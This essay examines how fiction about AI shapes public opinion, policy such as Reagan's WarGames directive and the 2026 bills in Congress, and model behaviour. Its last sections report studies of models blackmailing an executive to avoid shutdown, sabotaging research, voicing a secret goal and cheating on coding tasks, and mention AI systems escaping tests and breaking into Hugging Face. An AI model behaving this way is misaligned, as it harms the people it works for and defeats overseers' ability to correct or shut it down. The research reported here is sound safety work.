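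The best comparison beyond Europe and North America comes from Pew, which surveyed people in 25 countries in spring 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

That difference is hard to explain if Hollywood determines how frightened people are, because South Koreans have had plenty of opportunity to see *The Terminator*. Local stories with friendlier robots might explain some of it, but so might an economy built on electronics or a government that promotes AI. One poll question per country isn't enough to separate these explanations.

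### What changed in 2023

In Pew's surveys, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38% were in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. *The Terminator* was already 38 years old in 2022, so something newer must have caused the jump. ChatGPT had just come out, and AI researchers and company heads were publicly warning of extinction. Pew also changed the wording of its question after 2021, which may account for part of the increase.

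YouGov found a similar jump in Britain with a different question, which asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots and AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause rose in those 15 months, though nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%. The share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime did not rise, so people seem to have changed their minds more about what might cause extinction than about how likely it is.

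Decades of films may still have prepared people to find a talking computer sinister once they had one, and the timing of the jump in concern doesn't rule that out. But if films had been enough by themselves, concern should have been high before 2023.

Concern about extinction also fell again for a while. YouGov found that the share of respondents at least somewhat concerned slipped from 46% in April 2023 to 43% in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a late 2024 survey that seems to have used the same wording. A rise and fall within two years is more consistent with the influence of news than with a slow build-up from films.

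The evidence for the influence of news is more direct. In the 2020 survey that questioned the same people twice, following technology news predicted growing support for AI, whereas watching science fiction predicted almost no change. Coverage then was mostly favourable. Hoes and Gilardi later found that headlines about AI threatening humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, so news can evidently shift opinion in either direction.

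### Does using a chatbot calm people down?

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) tested this in April 2023, when many people had still never talked to a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the researchers compared them with participants who did not.

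People who had the conversation were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic view of its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but their fears about more abstract or speculative uses didn't change, nor did their hopes for what AI might do for society. This is roughly what we should expect, since a chat about dinner recipes gives people little reason to change their views about humanity's future.

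The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on those wider opinions. If half the participants talked to the chatbot, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. In field experiments on other subjects, films and broadcasts have an average effect of 0.11. The effect of one short conversation is also a poor guide to the effect of three years of daily use.

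Surveys conflict on whether people who use AI more worry about it less. Heavy users worried less in the 2026 Chapman survey. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected mostly negative effects on society, compared with 47% of all adults. But in an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Early users may have been people who read about AI, including warnings about it. People can also find a chatbot useful and fear what comes after it. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, the columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

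Americans as a whole have become more worried about AI even as more of them say they are knowledgeable about it. In Gallup's surveys, the share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the past year. The change is greatest among the young. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew they were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Most of them use chatbots, but they share the wider public's worry about the job market, and 73% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

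### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. If warnings from insiders change public opinion, polls from that month should show it.

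Two pollsters asked the same question before and after the warnings, and neither found much change. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected more harm than good from AI in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, even though that period also included the July break-in at Hugging Face, the most dramatic AI incident so far. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 39% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. With about 1,000 people in each poll, chance alone could produce a gap of up to four points.

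Many Americans already thought AI was developing too fast before the warnings. In May, 71% said so in a YouGov (2026) poll, compared with 64% in the Associated Press poll after the warnings. The pollsters' methods differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean that opinion softened, but there is little sign of a surge in alarm.

In September, YouGov reported growing worry about AI in both the US and Britain, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The warnings were about catastrophe, so questions about daily life may not show their effect.

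Concern about AI causing human extinction has changed most clearly along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives have had access to the same films, so fiction is a poor explanation for the gap. President Trump has dismissed the warnings and opposed a slowdown, and people may be following politicians they trust or reacting against ones they don't. Worry is still widespread among Trump's voters, 60% of whom saw at least a moderate risk in the *Politico* poll.

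Company heads have particular difficulty as messengers because most people don't trust them. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reported that, even before the September warnings, more than three in four adults under 35 doubted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei would act responsibly. Still, about half the people in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% took the warnings for marketing. People can distrust a company and still believe its warning.

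In March 2020, about 61% of Americans trusted technology companies to develop and use AI. The survey question was different then, so the size of the fall in trust is uncertain. *System Shock* was already 25 years old, and corporate villains had been common in films for at least as long, so the supply of stories about AI companies is unlikely to be what has turned people against them since 2020.

Many people are concerned about AI, but it is not voters' top issue. According to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities before the November 2026 elections.

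## Have these stories influenced policy and the people who make it?

The best-documented cases of fiction affecting computer policy involve films that American presidents watched at Camp David. None involves Wintermute, SHODAN or GLaDOS. The evidence for *WarGames* (1983) is strong, because participants describe the president's question, the answer, and a directive that followed. The evidence for a *Mission: Impossible* film in 2023 is one remark by an aide. Several AI bills proposed in Congress in 2026 resemble the law in *Neuromancer*, but their sponsors give other reasons.

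### Reagan's question about *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for a games company dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it the next night. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) uses interviews with participants and documents in Reagan's presidential library to reconstruct what happened next.

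The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail while some lawmakers tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Officials wrote a series of memos and studies, and Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers, 15 months after he had asked the question.

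This is unusually strong evidence that a film affected a decision, though most of the detail comes from Kaplan. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* dates Reagan's question to 8 June, but it takes the scene from Kaplan's book and so does not independently confirm his account.

Vessey could answer quickly because a small group of experts had worried about the problem for more than a decade. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and roam around in it. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). He knew the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he was concerned that other countries could do the same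 to the United States. Latham became the directive's main author.

Real hackers were also in the news in the summer of 1983, when the FBI tracked down young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. Some new policy on computer security would probably have come in the 1980s even without *WarGames*. The film seems to have affected when the president took an interest, while the experts decided what the directive contained.

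The film drew on the knowledge of those experts. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that a teenager could reach NORAD's computer by telephone, so they asked Ware, who had helped to design its software. He told them that some officers wanted to work from home at weekends and left a connection open. Ware was also an old friend of Latham's, and so had influenced the man who told the president the story was realistic. The film brought Ware's warning to the president, whom Ware had failed to reach in 16 years.

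*WarGames* also has a plot about AI, but Kaplan's account of the policy shows no sign of its influence. In the film, the military has given a computer control of its missiles because human officers hesitate to launch them, and the computer keeps playing its war game whether or not the war is real. Reagan's officials responded to the film's other plot, in which a teenager breaks into the computer over a telephone line. They had good reason to, since people were already breaking into computers, but a president worried about the AI plot might have asked Vessey about computer control of missiles instead.

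The directive put the NSA in charge of securing computers across the country, including those of businesses and private citizens, although the law barred the agency from spying on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sponsored a law that overrode the directive.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) mention in their Associated Press report, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* during a weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes.

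Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden. If Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The story grew as other outlets repeated it. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible*, presented the film as the start of his interest.

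Reed's remark supports neither version, and the dates are evidence against the headline. Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI in June 2023, the month before the film reached American cinemas, and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings in the months before the order, and he reviewed the final text with his aides in a 30-minute meeting that ran to 70 minutes.

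Boak and O'Brien describe plenty of other pressures. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing the White House to deal with harms that had already happened, such as mistaken arrests after faulty facial recognition.

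Some of these pressures match parts of the order. Biden's concern about fake images and voices led him to prioritise labelling AI-generated material. The rule about sharing safety tests comes closest to reflecting a worry about the Entity, but the order built on voluntary commitments that companies had already made. The film doesn't seem necessary to explain any part of the order.

Reed was promoting Biden's order, and a story about the president and Tom Cruise was bound to get attention. Even if Reed remembered the evening accurately, he described Biden as already worried and becoming somewhat more so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reagan's viewing of *WarGames* left much better evidence because he then asked officials for something they had to produce.

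### The campaigners who avoided the Terminator

Stories might also influence policy through the people who lobby for it. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Charli Carpenter interviewed leading activists who use the label "killer robots" in their campaign against autonomous weapons, and observed the campaign at important events. She and Kevin Young also tested whether the label made the public more hostile to these weapons.

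In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), Carpenter traces the campaign's history and argues that the activists were reacting to real developments in military robotics, not to films. The first group to raise the issue, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, did not refer to fiction in its mission statement. One of its founders, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, was concerned that a robot could not make the distinction between soldiers and civilians that the laws of war require. The first organisation to call for a ban compared autonomous weapons to existing weapons that went off when their victims came near.

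The campaigners tried to keep films out of the discussion. They chose a friendly robot called David Wreckham as their mascot and a plain picture of gears and crosshairs as their logo. They said in their first press release that they weren't talking about the Terminator. When delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate.

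The campaigners did call the weapons killer robots, but journalists had been comparing military robots to the Terminator since at least 2007, six years before the campaign began. Marc Garlasco, an experienced disarmament campaigner, compared the choice of name to advice from a character in *Game of Thrones*, who says that if people call you a name, you should make it your armour. He thought it best to mention science fiction once and then move on to the real world, because everyone would be thinking about it even if nobody mentioned it.

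Films may also have helped people in the debate understand each other, though this is a guess. Diplomats, soldiers, roboticists and human rights lawyers share little professional vocabulary, but most have probably heard of the Terminator and can use it to explain what they do or don't mean.

Fiction may have done more to delay the campaign than to start it. When the worried scientists first asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because they feared that people would treat the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style panic. The scientists' committee dates from 2009 and the campaign from April 2013, so this reluctance could account for a few years of the delay. This is unusually direct evidence of fiction affecting a decision.

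Activists whom critics have accused of scaremongering have a reason to play down the influence of films to a researcher. In the summary, Carpenter also defends the campaign against those critics. Interviews about what people did can't easily show why they first found the subject plausible, and Sharkey's colleagues had grown up with the same films as everyone else. But their arguments depended on the laws of war, which would be the same if nobody had made *The Terminator*.

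### Calling a danger science fiction

At the Geneva meeting, it was supporters of the weapons who brought up science fiction, to dismiss the campaign. The roboticist Ronald Arkin said the campaign's position relied on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, an expert on the laws of war, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. In February 2013, Greg McNeal had already accused the campaign in *Forbes* of using Hollywood characters to frighten people.

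People in the AI business have made similar remarks. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that the danger was too far off to work on. That is a reasonable thing to debate, but killer robots were a version of the concern that few AI researchers held.

The dismissal invites listeners to treat a claim about AI as silly because *The Terminator* is silly in some respects, with its time travel and robots in human skin. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the opposite mistake of treating a film as evidence that something will happen. A film is equally poor evidence that something won't happen. People wrote stories about submarines and moon landings before either existed.

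Dismissing a warning as science fiction is fair when the only reason for expecting the danger is that it happened in a film. That doesn't answer Sharkey, whose point about soldiers and civilians doesn't depend on a film. But officials with little time may not find out which kind of claim they are hearing, and they can avoid finding out by calling it science fiction.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has since used the phrase in the opposite way, as a reason to legislate. On 13 September 2026, he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that researchers and developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that AI was advancing far faster than anyone had assumed. "It's science fiction come to life," he added.

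He named no book or film. He said he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had been hearing about a threat to humanity for years, partly because so many AI companies are in his state. Like Biden three years earlier, he also complained that Congress had failed on social media. Science fiction seems to have given him a phrase for an opinion he had formed in other ways. Still, the phrase may be losing its force as a dismissal. Somebody who said in 2014 that AI systems would cooperate to break into a company would have sounded like a screenwriter. The same statement now describes the attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing.

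### Armed robots in the newspapers

Campaigners have little control over the pictures that appear beside their arguments. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on the Geneva meeting under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", with a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*, and a few other outlets used robots from *Battlestar Galactica*. Editors normally choose headlines and pictures, and writers told Carpenter they were often surprised and dismayed by the results.

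The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also complains about articles illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. In a list of common AI myths on its website, it says these articles sum up the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. It considers it a mistake to think the danger comes from consciousness, evil intentions or robots. The institute is concerned about AI whose goals differ from ours, which could cause harm with only an internet connection.

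These pictures may not frighten people much. In the 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, images of Skynet and Ultron on their own had no significant effect on support for AI. The pictures are more likely to mislead readers about what to look for. Someone who expects an armed robot may not recognise a program that cheats on its tests and alters the records. Wintermute and SHODAN would be better illustrations, since both do most of their harm through networks, doors and other people. But few readers would recognise either, and something without a body is hard to photograph.

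In November 2017 the institute released its own short fictional film, *Slaughterbots*, produced with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Campaigners showed it at another UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the film, a chief executive demonstrates a tiny drone on stage, as if it were a new phone. The drone recognises a dummy's face and blows a hole in its head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students.

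In *Slaughterbots*, as in *System Shock*, a corporation creates the dangerous machine, but the drones do exactly what their users want, so the film is about misuse rather than misaligned AI. It avoids two of the mistakes on the institute's list, since the drones are neither conscious nor malicious, but the danger still comes from armed robots. Experts also criticised the film. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued that it ignored the defences governments would develop. Its makers clearly believed that fiction could influence diplomats, but that does not show whether the diplomats changed their minds.

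### What AI researchers read

Fiction could also influence policy indirectly, through the people who build AI and later advise governments about it. *What AI researchers read* reports interviews with twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about the books they read for pleasure. The interviews suggest that literature plays a role in what researchers work on, why they chose the career, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine the technology's place in a future society.

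This was a pilot study of twenty people, which is enough to show that such influence occurs but not how common it is. The researchers were also describing their own past, and one who loved science fiction as a child may credit it for a career that owed more to a good mathematics teacher. Of the six areas, their accounts of how they explain their work are probably the easiest to believe without other evidence, since they know which stories they mention to an audience. It is much harder for them to remember accurately what drew them to a field twenty years ago.

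The clearest mark any of the three characters has left on real technology is the name of Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. The programmer John Matherly launched it in 2009 and named it after the villain of *System Shock*. It finds webcams, routers, factory controllers and other devices, including many that their owners have left open to anyone. The name fits because SHODAN watches the player through the station's security cameras. But it shows only that Matherly knew the game, since he could have built the same search engine and called it something else.

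Some companies have taken ideas for their products from fiction, as well as names. Amazon's executives have said that the talking computer in *Star Trek* inspired Alexa. When Elon Musk's company xAI introduced its chatbot Grok in 2023, it said it had modelled the program on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel, and given it some wit and a rebellious streak. In May 2024, as OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, its chief executive Sam Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

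Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the AI in *Her*, said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI stopped using a voice that many people thought sounded like hers, but said that it belonged to another actor and was not meant to imitate her. OpenAI's admiration for the film was selective, since the AI in *Her* eventually leaves its owner, along with every other AI of its kind.

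All of these companies borrowed from helpful or entertaining fictional machines, which fits David Kirby's argument that seeing a technology in use makes people want it. Fiction may therefore influence builders mostly by making AI more appealing, even while campaigners and journalists use fiction to warn about it. However, these are public statements by companies with products to sell, and a reference to a beloved film is good advertising whether or not the film influenced any engineer.

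### The Turing Registry and the bills in Congress

In *Neuromancer*, the Turing Registry polices AIs that try to make themselves more intelligent. Such policing was fiction in 1984, but by December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, the most capable models.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, by two Democrats and a Republican, is still a draft.

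*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table shows their main differences alongside the rules in the novel.

| | Turing Registry | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks the AI** | The Registry's agents | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
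| **Before release** | The novel doesn't say | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Models must meet government safety standards |
| **Self-improvement** | A crime | No direct limit | No direct limit | The government could limit its pace |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the law in *Neuromancer*. It would let the government require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, and to maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. A company could presumably still use AI to improve AI within those limits, whereas the novel's law does not allow this at all.

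The bills and the Registry also regulate different parties. Turing agents police the machines and the individuals who help them, and seem to leave the Tessier-Ashpools alone. The American proposals put duties on the companies. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would face civil penalties for violations and would be liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. If that law applied in the novel, the family would be liable for the deaths of the Turing agents Wintermute kills.

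Gibson's Registry is international, while all three bills would create American regulators, so a company or government elsewhere could carry on regardless. Case meets the Turing agents when the plan is well advanced, but evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would step in earlier, testing models before a company used them even internally. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which is a long time at the current pace of development, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

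A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, resembles a milder form of the shotgun wired to every AI's forehead in *Neuromancer*. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The bill requires the developer to have the switch, whereas the Registry holds the gun in the novel, so firing it doesn't depend on the owner's willingness.

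The SAFE AI Act's sponsors cite real events as their reasons for it, and the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions no fiction. In it, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments", and Don Beyer cites recent incidents and warnings from experts.

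According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had led her to support the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. Another bill would monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Rep. George Whitesides's office announced it in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which cited a system that had escaped from a test and broken into another organisation's computers.

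Politicians would probably not cite a novel even if it had influenced them. The disarmament groups knew that a link with science fiction could make a serious proposal look foolish, and congressional staff presumably know this too. The absence of *Neuromancer* from these announcements is therefore only weak evidence that it had no influence. Better evidence would have to come from early drafts or the people who wrote them.

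The resemblance also has a likely common source. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". This worry was almost twenty years old when Gibson published his novel, and AI researchers could have taken it from Good without reading any fiction. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, so he, like Ware with *WarGames*, contributed to a film that people now cite when they discuss his subject.

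## Do stories about evil AI make real AI systems behave worse?

In small experiments, training a language model on documents about badly behaved AI can make it behave worse. It is much less certain that novels, films and games have this effect on the AI systems people use. Training data also contains news reports, research papers and blog posts about the same dangers, and the main experiments mix these with fiction. None of the experiments measures the separate effect of stories about Wintermute, SHODAN or GLaDOS.

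### How a model could learn from villains

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic compare a language model to an author who has to know how a variety of characters would behave. Post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. The model learns early on that the assistant is an AI, so it may fill in the rest of the character from other AIs in its training text. Marks and colleagues consider many fictional AIs, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, bad role models.

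The danger should be greatest in situations that post-training didn't cover. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of polite conversations, but never on what to do when it is handling a company's email and reads that somebody is about to switch it off. The model still has to produce a response, and the most familiar one may be what an AI in a thriller would do.

Models learn from a lot of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. There is also evidence that descriptions of a character can change a model's behaviour. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, although they had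 never trained it on examples of Pangolin doing so.

In a more sinister example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a standard thought experiment about AI risk, and they think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. But their opening required the model to name a secret goal, so the example is better evidence of where the model draws such a goal from than of whether it has one.

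In March 2025, Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner described a wider worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He wrote that training AI on predictions that AI will have bad goals may help make those predictions true. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner later called the problem "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

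In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), researchers at Anthropic led by Roger Grosse estimated how much individual training passages had raised the probability of particular replies. When an early version of Anthropic's assistant said it did not want to be shut down, the passages that most influenced the reply were largely science fiction about lifelike AIs, many of which wanted to survive. But one of the top passages was about a man struggling to survive in a desert and had no AI in it.

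The assistant had also given two replies while playing a power-hungry AI. The passages that most influenced those replies were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. The method is approximate, and these are only three replies, but they suggest that warnings about AI may influence models as much as novels do.

### The blackmail tests of 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known example of AI systems acting like film villains. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to an invented firm's emails. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and that he was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. Anthropic calls this kind of harmful behaviour agentic misalignment.

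The 96% is the share of runs in which one model chose blackmail in one invented situation, not an estimate of how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. The choice of options matters a great deal. In a later experiment by Gomez, described in Hryszko's *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (2026), blackmail fell from 38.7% of runs to 1.2% when ten models had an independently run channel for raising concerns.

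The result is still worrying. Nobody had asked the models to blackmail anyone, and an honest employee with no acceptable way to keep a job would lose it rather than resort to blackmail. Instructions not to endanger people reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

Models in the tests also blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning. This could happen whether or not they were continuing a story, since characters in a story also treat its events as real.

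### Anthropic's explanation

Almost a year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4, the family of models that includes Opus 4. Training in good behaviour might have rewarded the wrong thing. Training in other skills might have caused the blackmail as a side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

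Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the test let it send emails. Anthropic's researchers think this difference is largely responsible for the model's bad behaviour in the test. When they later added tools to some of the training conversations, behaviour in the tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use there.

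They believe the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of how an AI would behave in one. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction stories.

In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. The test doesn't show where the other characters' behaviour came from, and the model misbehaved quite often even when the AI was called Claude.

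The researchers also took a model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of new stories, about as much text as 130 novels. Other AI models wrote the stories, in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After the same general training in conversation, the model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less than one that was not.

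A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the team added about 12,000 stories that described a character's inner life, such as how it handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. These reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test, compared with the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

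### Teaching the reasons

The same team got results at least as good without stories. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained why the bad action was wrong, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

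Three million tokens of conversations in which the AI gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour was 19%.

This 19% can't be compared with the 19% for constitution documents and stories to rank the methods, because the advice results are averages over three tests on a finished model, while the other figure is for blackmail alone, in a model with much less post-training. But the advice conversations worked without depending directly on correcting a model's picture of AI characters. Their success supports the idea of a gap in training, but it is little evidence of what originally filled that gap.

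### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on stories about well-behaved AI with models that skipped this step. Their results show that stories can improve behaviour, but the claim that science fiction caused the bad behaviour is still an inference. The stories could help even a model that had never encountered a fictional villain, by giving it an example to follow. The study did not remove stories about evil AI from pretraining, or give another group of models the same amount of fiction without any AI.

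Their case against the other two explanations also has a weakness. They put several models through reinforcement learning and found that behaviour kept improving, even in the model without constitution documents. They take this as a sign that such training had not caused the blackmail. However, they chose training tasks aimed at making models harmless, so the results could not show whether training in coding or other skills makes models behave worse. There is some evidence that it can. Hryszko cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research.

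### Adding and removing text about AI

The most direct test is to change the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small models on data that differed mainly in its text about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. For other models, they added invented documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one.

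The table shows the share of bad choices. The added documents covered the situations in the "matched" questions but not those in the "new" ones. The last column shows results for matched questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | New questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
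| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI led models to make fewer bad choices, as the hypothesis predicts, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped far more. These examples often showed an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, which a model that had seen little text about AI could not have learned.

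The results for examples of AI behaving badly are harder to interpret. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout pretraining, they had a small effect on questions that matched the examples and none on new ones. After post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on an ordinary amount of text about AI. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. Bad examples added at the end of pretraining did lasting harm, but they made up half of the last billion tokens, a far larger share than in normal training.

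Science fiction appears throughout ordinary training data, so the models that received bad examples throughout training are the closer comparison. The extra villains seem to have done those models no lasting harm. But the model trained with most discussion of AI removed also did somewhat better than the ordinary one after post-training. The experiment is stronger evidence that text about AI influences models in general than that more villains make models worse.

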